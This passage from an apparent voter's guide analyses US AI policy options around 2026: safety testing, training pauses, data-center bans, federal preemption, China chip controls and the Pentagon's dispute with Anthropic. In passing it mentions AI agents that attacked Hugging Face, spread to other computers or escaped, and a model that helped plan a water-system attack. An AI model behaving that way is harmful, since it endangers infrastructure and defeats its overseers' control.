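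The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. That estimate comes from a model with many assumptions, so the exact figure deserves little trust. The effect would still be small, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue during the pause.

### Arguments about mandatory testing

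The main argument for making tests compulsory is that a careful company loses much less to its rivals when they all have to wait for the same tests. Without that rule, a company that finds a worrying flaw a week before release loses customers if it waits, and a rival may release something just as dangerous in the meantime. Another argument, familiar from drug and aircraft testing, is that the people who would suffer from a bad release never agreed to take the risk.

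Critics reply that the tests aren't good enough. In a hypothetical group of 200 new models, 10 are dangerous. A test catches 8 of those 10, but it also fails 19 of the 190 safe ones. Of the 27 models that fail, only about 30% are dangerous. Of the 173 that pass, 2 are dangerous, or about 1%, compared with 5% before the test.

Both sides could quote these results, because testing removed most of the danger but most of the models it held up were safe. Whether testing is worth doing depends on the cost of each mistake. If holding up a safe model costs $100 million, holding up 19 costs $1.9 billion. Catching eight dangerous models is worth that much if each would have done at least $240 million in damage, leaving aside the cost of the tests and of delaying the dangerous models. Amodei's September warning was about hundreds of billions of dollars. Someone who expects AI accidents to resemble ordinary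 software failures would estimate far less damage and could reasonably oppose the tests.

Another objection is that companies may use a model for months before releasing it, as they do with models that write their code. The law could address this by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally as well as before it sells one. That would have brought the July prototype closer to being covered by the law, but it would also put government testers inside the research process, which companies would resist much more strongly.

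Vice President Vance has claimed that heavy rules protect the largest companies. The arithmetic supports this, since testing that costs $10 million per model would add 1% to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion on a model, but 50% to those of a startup that spends $20 million. Desai, who wants stricter audits, also worries that small firms couldn't afford them.

Lawmakers could exempt any model that cost less than, say, $100 million to train. This solves the startup's problem for now, but as methods improve, a $20 million model might do what a $1 billion model does today. A rule based on ability would cover that $20 million model, but it would also apply to some startups, and the government could pay for their tests. A candidate who is mainly worried about small companies should find one of these versions acceptable, so one who rejects them all probably has a different main objection.

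### Arguments about a pause

A pause is meant to give researchers time to look for better ways to control AI agents, and governments time to set up the testing offices they lack. Supporters want government to order a pause because companies find it hard to stop alone. Joe Benton's former colleagues at Anthropic felt trapped for this reason.

Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* reports that Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago and a possible presidential candidate, replied when asked about a pause, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Emanuel was thinking mostly of energy policy, but the question applies just as well to safety. If nobody built a testing office during a six-month pause, the country would end up about where it started. A supporter can answer this objection by saying what work has to happen during the pause and who would do it.

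If AI speeds up medical research, a pause would also mean that some patients die waiting for treatments that would otherwise have come sooner. Supporters can answer that a delay of a few months is worth it to avoid a catastrophe, but that holds only if the pause makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely, and nobody has good evidence of how much it would reduce the risk.

Opponents add that chips would keep improving during a pause in training, so companies would move faster afterwards and a one-year pause might delay progress by less than a year. They also say that the leading companies would keep selling their existing models while newcomers couldn't train better ones. This objection about large companies is also raised against testing, but it is stronger here because a pause would keep even a startup that could pass the tests from competing.

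The most common objection to a pause is that other countries would keep developing AI. A campaign called Team Human, which Hiscott and Hendrycks describe, demands an international agreement to slow AI down everywhere. Such a treaty would need inspectors who could tell whether a large data center was training a forbidden model. Governments would have to let foreign inspectors near some of their most valuable secrets, or trust one another without checking.

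### The construction ban as a hard case

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has called on the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control." Separately, in late 2025, he became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on new data centers. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez leads the moratorium bill in the House, but her chief of staff declined to comment when Axios asked whether she also supported halting the technology.

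Her position is hard to interpret because people can cheer for a construction ban for quite different reasons, as with Cait Conley's audience in New York. Someone who fears superintelligence would like the ban because it would leave companies with less computing power to train it.

A ban would slow AI only partly, and only after a delay. It doesn't affect existing data centers, so it would have stopped none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Suppose companies' computing power would have doubled in two years, but a ban holds it steady, while better methods each year halve the computing needed for a given result. After two years, companies could do four times as much as at the start, compared with eight times without the ban. Without the ban, they would have reached four times after 16 months, so the ban sets them back eight months. That delay could matter a great deal, but a voter who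 heard "moratorium" might expect progress to stop.

A national ban goes too far as a remedy for local complaints, because it would stop even a data center that pays for its own power in a town that wants the jobs. Representative Ro Khanna told Axios that he supports a pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, which fits local complaints better. That pause would do less to slow companies down, since they can build in Texas instead. The same is true of New York's one-year moratorium on the largest data centers and of the one-year moratorium that Mike Rogers supported in Michigan, if it would apply only there.

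The condition for lifting a construction ban is the best clue to its purpose. A ban that ends once developers pay for power lines and water is meant to address local costs, while one that ends only after independent testers show that companies can control their models is meant to prevent catastrophe. A long list of unrelated conditions suggests that the ban is a bargaining tool, which can be respectable as long as the candidate admits it and says which conditions matter most.

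Few politicians have been willing to discuss the difference. Axios questioned nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates, and about half didn't respond. None endorsed a halt to the technology, but almost none criticized the idea.

### A model fails on Monday

Suppose a company plans to release a new model on Friday. On Monday the model fails a safety test by helping a tester plan an attack on a water system. Who may stop the release, under what law, and for how long?

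In December 2026, the company itself most clearly has the power to postpone a release, for as long as it likes. If it has signed the accord, its internal team should make sure the problem is fixed, and the board committee should hear about it. The directors or the chief executive could postpone the release. The outside auditor could object to the release but not prevent it.

The federal government could ask the company to wait, but couldn't require it to under the June order, which disclaims the power to require approval. The government used other powers in June to suspend foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but keeping a model from Americans is a different step. A president might try to use emergency powers to do that, and the courts would then have to decide whether those powers allow it. A federal judge could issue a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts no more than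 14 days, but someone would first have to show by Friday that the release would probably break an existing law.

The case also shows that a law can stop the release only if it gives someone the power to block it. Some popular proposals would do little that week. The audits, reports and whistleblower protections in the House draft might reveal the failure, but none of them would stop the release by itself. A pause in training would come too late because the company has already trained the model. A construction moratorium would have no effect. A shutdown requirement would help only after Friday, if the model caused trouble and the switch worked.

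In the earlier example, a model that fails one test has only a 30% chance of being dangerous, so banning it indefinitely would be harsh. If a second team runs a different, equally accurate test, and the two tests' errors are independent, a model that fails both has a 77% chance of being dangerous. But the second test would also clear about one in five of the dangerous models that the first one caught. A law might therefore let a federal office block a release for 30 days while a second team runs its own test. The company could appeal to a judge, and the block would end unless the second test confirmed the problem or the office found another serious one. A candidate doesn't need to offer this exact plan, but should have some idea of who can block a release and when the block expires.

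### Four questions about requirements

This is a good opening question because it requires no technical knowledge: "A company will release a new AI model on Friday. On Monday it fails a safety test. Who should be able to stop the release, under what law, and for how long?" To answer informatively, a candidate would name an office and a time limit, and acknowledge if Congress would first have to pass a law. "We need strong guardrails" answers none of the three parts. A candidate who opposes government control can say that the company should decide and that victims can sue, but should then say whether someone hurt by an attack on a water system, for example, could win.

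A second question is about the accord: "AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. Should the law require it, and who should choose the auditor?" Supporters of a law should say what happens after a bad audit. Those who would let the company choose the auditor should explain what would keep the auditor honest. Opponents might want to see the first audits before deciding. That is a fair answer if they give a date for deciding, but it is weak if they would keep waiting whatever the audits found.

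On shutdown, the interviewer can ask, "Suppose a company's AI agents are spreading to other people's computers. Who should be able to order a shutdown, even if hospitals that use the same model lose it for a day?" Mentioning hospitals makes it harder to endorse a shutdown without thinking. In a good answer, the candidate distinguishes the ability to stop a system from the authority to order it, and might mention regular drills or a backup for emergency services. A candidate who opposes legally requiring a shutdown switch could argue that companies already have good reason to build one, and then explain what should happen if a company refuses to use it.

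People often use "pause" without distinguishing between AI training and data center construction, so the last question names both: "Would you stop companies from training more powerful AI models, from building new data centers, both or neither? What would have to happen before they could start again?" A candidate who supports either ban should give a condition that someone could check, such as a working federal testing office or a rule that developers pay for their own power. The interviewer can ask a candidate who supports both bans which one they would give up to pass the other. If a candidate says neither, the interviewer should ask whether any event would change that, and whether they would have objected when OpenAI stopped its own training in September.

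## Federal, state or local: who should make the rules

President Trump has been trying since 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, but he can't do it alone. An executive order can direct federal officials, but overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

### What each office can do

| Office | What it can do about AI | What it can't do alone |
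|---|---|---|
| President | Direct federal agencies, sign or veto bills, negotiate with other countries | Cancel a state law |
| Member of Congress | Vote on national rules, federal money and whether to override the states | Enforce a law |
| Governor | Sign or veto state bills, run state agencies and decide what AI they buy | Write a new statute |
| State attorney general | Investigate companies and sue those that break existing law | Give AI companies new duties |
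| State legislator | Write state rules for AI companies and tax rules for data centers | Keep Congress from overriding them |
| Mayor or county commissioner | Decide on zoning and permits, and on how local agencies use AI | Set safety rules for frontier models |

A good question for a county commissioner is "Would you approve a data center if the developer refused to disclose how much water it would use?", because the commissioner may face that vote within months and has neighbors who want the jobs. A US senator can say no without risking anything, because the Senate doesn't vote on data center permits.

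By contrast, "Would you vote to override California's AI law if the federal law replacing it were weaker?" is a useful question for senators, who disagree about it and may have to cast that vote in 2027. A county commissioner can only offer an opinion. An attorney general can't vote on it either, but a small change makes the question useful: "If the federal government sued to block this state's AI law, would you defend the law in court?"

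### A floor or a ceiling

Preemption means that a higher level of government overrides or blocks the laws of a lower one. Congress can preempt state laws in two ways. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, as the federal minimum wage does. A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more. If Congress gave AI companies 15 days to report a dangerous incident, New York could require a report within three days under a floor but not under a ceiling.

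Congress can also block state laws without putting any rule in their place. It did this with airline fares in 1978, when it barred states from regulating them and began to phase out federal control so that competition would set fares. Politicians can call any of these policies "a national standard" or "a national framework," so a candidate who uses either phrase should say what a state could still do.

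### What Congress has tried

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. By November Republicans were promoting similar language again, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That attempt also failed when Republicans dropped the language from the defense bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

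Trump then signed his December 2025 order to sue states and withhold money from them. Six months later, states were still regulating AI, and doing so more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move toward preemption since the order.

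Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most serious attempt at a compromise. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have made the main requirements of the leading state safety laws national. In return, it would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, lists some state laws the draft would have blocked, including a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI.

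The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." Its *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reports that 56% of likely voters surveyed in Obernolte's district opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic risk. Obernolte could answer that he wanted to extend those laws to the whole country, and a question about "weakening" them doesn't measure what voters think of extending them nationally.

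In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), states could not set requirements for what AI developers disclose about catastrophic risks, who audits them, or which incidents they report. States could still protect children, regulate the use of AI and decide what their own agencies buy. A state kill-switch requirement doesn't obviously fall into any of these three restricted areas, so California might have lost the audits that Governor Newsom's advisers are considering but kept the kill switch.

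Under the bill, state attorneys general could still sue a company, but not while the US attorney general was suing it over the same violations. If a state sued first, a later federal case would put the state's case on hold. A federal government that wanted to go easy on a company could use this to delay state lawsuits.

The bill would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. That would have given the federal government a clear power to stop the dangerous Friday release in the earlier example.

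The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no further action. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan were among ten members who urged House leaders that week to move faster.

On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a rival to the FRONTIER Act for the new Congress to consider. Both proposals include incident reporting, outside checks and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. But Jacobs calls hers "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy likes that it leaves room for Utah's own safeguards.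 The sponsors of both bills would answer yes to "Do you support federal safety rules for frontier AI?", so that question would not reveal their main disagreement, which is over the states' role.

Trump could veto either one. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a reason for Congress to write a light law. Trump could also refuse to sign a bill unless it preempts state laws. Members who want strong federal rules should say whether they would accept preemption to get his signature.

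### The laws that Congress might override

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), its main requirements are that developers of advanced models publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report serious incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

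New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Industry-backed groups later spent heavily to defeat the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text close to California's. Companies must still report incidents within 72 hours, and the law creates a new state oversight office. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

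The largest fine is now 0.3% of what a company spends on a $1 billion model. The ban mattered more because it would have given New York a legal basis for objecting before a release. Under the amended law, the state mostly learns what a company is doing. Voters could also ask anyone running for governor, "Which part of the original RAISE Act would you have removed before signing it?"

Illinois has since passed a frontier law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found a pattern across the states in which the strictest bills failed and those that resembled companies' existing practice became law.

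### The case for one national rule

A company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere. It can't easily train separate versions for California and Kentucky, so a strict rule about training in one large state would affect people who have no vote there. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes a similar argument from the White House, which describes AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that also affects foreign policy and national security. But the three state laws mostly require companies to disclose and report information, and a company can send New York an extra report without changing the model.

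Supporters also worry about the cost of complying with fifty different laws. If one state's law costs a company $2 million a year, fifty unrelated laws would cost it $100 million. But if the laws were similar enough that each one after the first added only a tenth as much, all fifty would cost $11.8 million. So far there are three laws, and they are similar. The cost argument will become much stronger if states start to pass conflicting laws.

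States have a harder time matching federal expertise. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and fifty states can't all hire them. Trahan's office proposed raising the federal AI testing center's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year, a sum few states would spend.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Overall, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Most (57%) also thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, though the data center disputes of 2026 suggest otherwise.

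The survey is weaker evidence for federal control than it appears, because it didn't include state legislators or members of Congress, who might have given similar answers. Officials can also want rules even if they don't feel able to write them. Support for regulating AI rose between the two surveys, from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans.

### The case for state authority

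States have acted faster than Congress. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than eight months when Saxena counted the bills stuck in the House. But speed helps only with problems within a state's authority. California can require a report about an escaped AI agent, but it can't negotiate with China or order the Pentagon to share intelligence about an attack.

States can also try different rules and copy whatever works. If warnings were useful under New York's three-day deadline but came too late under California's 15-day deadline, Congress would know which to choose. Such comparisons work less well for rare disasters. If neither state had a catastrophe in ten years, Congress wouldn't know which law, if either, had prevented one.

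Supporters of state laws object most strongly to the FRONTIER Act's timing. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, points out that the act would block state laws immediately, while the market of private auditors it relies on would take years to set up. ARI also objects that the preemption would never expire, unlike the three-year version in the June draft. The sponsors could reply that the government would have only 180 days to write the auditing rules, and that general laws on fraud or injury would still apply. But finding, licensing and training auditors takes longer than writing rules for them.

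Congress could avoid a gap between state and federal rules by letting each state requirement stand until its federal replacement is working. Companies would have some duplicate paperwork for a year or two. A candidate who wants one national rule for efficiency should find this easy to accept, and one who rejects it may mainly want fewer rules. LawAI, which studies law and AI, took a similar middle position on the June draft. It called the draft the best federal attempt so far, but wanted it to preempt less state law before it passed.

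### What Kentucky's candidates said

Before Kentucky's Senate primaries in May 2026, the Lexington Herald-Leader asked nine candidates about AI. Horn reports in *Kentucky's Senate candidates divided on how to handle artificial intelligence* that all nine sympathized with communities that don't want data centers, but they split almost evenly on preemption.

| Answer on preemption | Candidates |
|---|---|
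| For | Andy Barr, Daniel Cameron, Nate Morris (Republicans) |
| Against | Michael Faris (Republican), Charles Booker, Pamela Stevenson (Democrats) |
| Open to the idea, or undecided | Logan Forsythe, Amy McGrath, Dale Romans (Democrats) |

The candidates' answers about data centers did not show voters how they differed, but their answers about federal preemption differed even within each party. Cameron preferred guidance from Washington over California "dictating the rules for the rest of the country." Stevenson thought states should keep their autonomy. Faris said his Republican opponents wanted preemption because their wealthy donors did.

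The three Republicans in favor hoped for Trump's endorsement, so their answers may reflect loyalty to him as much as a view about the states. Morris mostly praised the president's intentions. Forsythe, by contrast, said that uniform rules would be easier and fairer but that he didn't trust the Trump administration to write them. A preemption law could outlast several presidents, so an interviewer could have asked Forsythe what protections would make such a law safe under a president he distrusted, and asked Barr whether he would still want a single national rule if a Democrat's appointees wrote it.

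### How Europe divides the work

The European Union also has to decide which rules to set centrally and which to leave to its 27 member countries. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies directly in all of them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Countries generally can't add stricter rules on matters the act covers, although they may give workers more protection. They also keep control of their armed forces and national security.

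Europe has something close to a ceiling, but it wrote common rules before it restricted national ones. It also centralized more than Obernolte and Trahan proposed. Under their proposal, American states would still write their own rules for the use of AI, whereas European countries mostly enforce rules they jointly agreed on.

### Three questions about who decides

"Would you block state AI laws before a federal law replaces them?"

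This question suits anyone running for Congress or president. A no is informative if the candidate specifies what the federal law would have to contain before it replaced state laws. A candidate can defend a yes by arguing that some state laws do more harm than having none, but should name one and explain the harm. "We need one national standard" doesn't answer the question, because it leaves out what happens in the meantime. The interviewer can follow up with, "If Congress passes a law but its audits won't start for two years, when should the state laws end?"

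If Congress gave AI companies 15 days to report a dangerous incident, should New York be allowed to keep its three-day deadline? Some people want the earlier warning, and others want companies to follow the same rule in every state.

The question distinguishes supporters of a federal floor from supporters of a ceiling without using either word. Supporters of a floor should say whether they would block any state rule, such as one that contradicted federal law. Supporters of a ceiling should say how Congress would shorten the deadline if 15 days proved too long. Candidates on either side can then say whether their answer would change if the other party held the White House.

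"If Congress passes no AI laws next year, what is one rule you would want this state to adopt, and what is one you would leave to the federal government?"

This question is for candidates for governor or state legislature. A good answer sticks to what a state can do, such as requiring incident reports from companies that operate there, and leaves treaties to the president. Candidates should also say what they would do if the federal government threatened to withhold money. A candidate who would leave all the rules to the federal government should explain why waiting is better than passing a state law that Congress could later replace.

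## National security: China, chips and military use

The president and Congress are responsible for export controls, treaties and the armed forces. When candidates for federal office talk about national security, they may have one of three aims: to stay ahead of rival states, above all China; to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals; or to limit how their own country's military and intelligence agencies use AI.

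These aims can conflict. If an American company published its best model for anyone to download, it might win foreign customers from Chinese rivals, but a criminal gang could download it too. If the Pentagon could use AI however it liked, it might pull ahead of China's army, but Americans would have less protection from surveillance.

### The race argument

Vice President Vance thinks that excessive regulation could hand China the advantage, as Stokel-Walker notes. Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

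1. It matters a great deal that the United States stays ahead of China in AI.
2. Rules at home would cost it the lead.
3. China would not hold back in return.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the results of moving too fast.

A candidate who rejects any one of these can favor rules at home without contradiction. Before testing them, an interviewer should find out which lead the candidate means.

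| Lead | What being ahead means | Who was ahead in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Having the most capable frontier models | The United States, by some months |
| Chips | Having the fastest AI chips, and enough of them | The United States in design, though Taiwan makes most of the chips |
| Adoption | Getting more use out of AI in factories, offices and public services | Unclear, with China strong in robots and cheap models |
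| Military use | Using AI better in intelligence, planning and weapons | Hard for outsiders to tell |

Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarizes Stanford University's annual AI Index, which puts the United States ahead in private investment and China ahead in robots and research publications. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that some Chinese models cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as similar American ones, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). The center also thought Chinese models could already help with intelligence analysis and military planning, but that slow responses and heavy energy use had kept China's army from using them widely. Candidates who say "we have to beat China" may be worried about manufacturing or about weapons, and these concerns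 call for different policies.

### How far behind China is

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3. The next day, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found K3 well behind the best American models in hacking. The testers gave the models 41 known flaws in a web browser's software. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any program on the victim's computer, and K3 managed none. In a simulated break-in at a company, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

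According to the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the federal AI testing center, put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind in April. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that a Chinese model from June matched an American one from the previous December. The gap is shorter in hacking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months for recent Chinese models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

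Campaigns may prefer to give the gap as a percentage, which sounds much smaller than a lag in months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence figure for June, and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. These figures are compatible with a half-year lag, because models from both countries now get nearly everything right on older tests. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91% of a set of graduate-level science questions and the American GPT-5.5 correctly answered 95%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%.

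The gap may now be growing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months. For models that outsiders can test, a fair estimate for December 2026 is six months, give or take three. The real lead could be longer because Anthropic has paused general release of its newest models, although Chinese companies may be holding something back too.

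### Testing the four premises

Even a six-month lead gives defenders useful time. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run the model at home and strip out its safeguards. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building software attacks, and it refused none of them. When an American model becomes capable of a new kind of attack, hospitals and power companies therefore have perhaps half a year to make repairs before criminals can download something similar. This is a good reason to want a lead and to want American companies to warn the hospitals promptly, which a law could require.

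Whether rules would make the United States lose its lead over China depends on the rule. If American companies were seven months ahead and each new model had to wait three months for tests, their lead in released models would shrink to four months. It would not shrink again with the next model, because the companies could keep working during the tests. If they instead stopped training for a year while China carried on at the same pace, they would end up five months behind. So the race argument is far stronger against a long pause by one country than against testing, and it has almost no force against a duty to report incidents.

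Would China hold back on AI? The United States and China both keep racing while voicing concerns about the risks, according to the Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). China does already make companies pass a security review before they offer chatbots to the public, though the review is largely about political content. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give up anything it wanted, and the agreement included no inspections. A limit on training frontier models would require both sides to give up a great deal, so it would need inspectors. They would probably start with chips, which are easier to count than lines of code, as long as the inspectors know where the chips are.

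The last premise compares two dangers, and whether a candidate accepts it depends largely on their beliefs about catastrophic risk. Anyone who makes the race argument relies on some estimate of how much racing changes each danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that racing lowers the chance of China taking the lead from 40% to 20% but raises the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 5%. Racing then reduces one risk by 20 percentage points and increases the other by three, so it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be less than about seven times as bad as a Chinese lead. On those numbers, someone who pictures the catastrophe as a week of power cuts would race, but someone who pictures human extinction would not.

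### How chip export controls work

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of advanced chips, and American companies design the best ones. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required companies to get a license before sending China the most powerful chips, those that exceed its performance limits. The department can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology.

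Limits on chip exports to China change with politics. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a fairly powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China if the government received a 25% cut. A candidate who supports "export controls" might therefore mean a near-total ban or something close to a tax.

Chinese companies have two main ways around the controls. They can use a middleman in another country, who orders the computers and quietly ships them to China. Or they can leave the chips in a country such as Malaysia and use them over the internet. The second method may not break the rules, because renting time on a computer is not obviously an export.

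Supporters of strict export controls say a chip shortage keeps Chinese models behind. Opponents say the controls push China to build its own chip industry and cost American companies money they could spend on research. The evidence is mixed. Chinese models are still behind, but they narrowed the gap in early 2026 despite the controls, partly by using smuggled chips.

### The Nvidia hearings

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered House investigators' questions in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, 2026, and testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the main subjects as smuggling, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

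| Claim | Where it stood on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smugglers are getting Nvidia chips into China | Huang said under oath that he believes this |
| Chinese developers use restricted chips remotely in Southeast Asia | The committee's chairman cited reports of it |
| Nvidia broke the export rules | Huang denies it, and Congress is still investigating |
| Huang lied to the public and to investors | Senator Elizabeth Warren's accusation |
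| The former Megaspeed executive has ties to Chinese intelligence | US officials reportedly suspect it |

Huang had not acknowledged the smuggling before that week, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. He said Nvidia had complied with the export rules and was working to strengthen its safeguards, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

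What Nvidia knew is harder to establish. The House committees, which have accused Huang, counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in his private session, or about one per page of transcript (PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026)). Documents would be better evidence, and Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the government had told the company. The Senate committee has also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

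The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that senators of both parties were "of one mind" about keeping advanced chips from China, so "Would you stop chip smuggling?" is not a useful question. Senators are more likely to disagree about legal sales, for which Warren blamed the Trump administration as well as Huang. A candidate who thinks three months of safety tests would give China the lead, but would let Nvidia sell China better chips, should be asked to reconcile those positions. The candidate might answer that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. A useful follow-up would then be "Which chips would be too good to sell?"

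### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. It would not allow lethal autonomous warfare, because it thought Claude was not reliable enough. It also would not allow mass surveillance of Americans, because it thought existing law had not anticipated what AI can do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

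On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers military systems, or perhaps invoke a law that compels essential companies to serve the government. After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label.

The administration's best argument is that the elected president, not an unelected company like Anthropic, should decide how the military fights. Anthropic agreed that military decisions belong to the government and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The lawsuits were about the penalty, not the Pentagon's right to buy a different model, which everyone seems to accept.

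The government had used two different laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. On August 27 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. It found no basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

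Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The Washington ruling stands in the meantime.

Neither court decided whether a machine may choose whom to kill, or whether an agency may use AI to watch millions of Americans. A restriction in Anthropic's contract protects nobody once the Pentagon buys from a company that doesn't impose it. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" rules out only what the law already prohibits, so a candidate who shares Anthropic's concerns should say what law Congress ought to pass.

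### Autonomous weapons and ten seconds to decide

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing international rules for such weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

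Much of the argument is about human control. A person can reasonably be said to control an attack if they know what the target is and why the machine chose it, have enough time to judge the choice for themselves, can stop the attack, and will have to answer for the decision. Politicians of almost any view can promise to keep "a human in the loop," so it helps to apply this definition to a specific case.

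Suppose a machine identifies a truck as a rocket launcher, and an officer has ten seconds to approve the strike. That is plenty of time if the officer has been watching the truck for an hour and saw soldiers load the rockets. But an officer who has never seen the truck and gets a blurry picture with the words "94% certain" can only decide whether to trust the machine. If the weapon fires when the time runs out, a strike can also go ahead simply because the officer was distracted.

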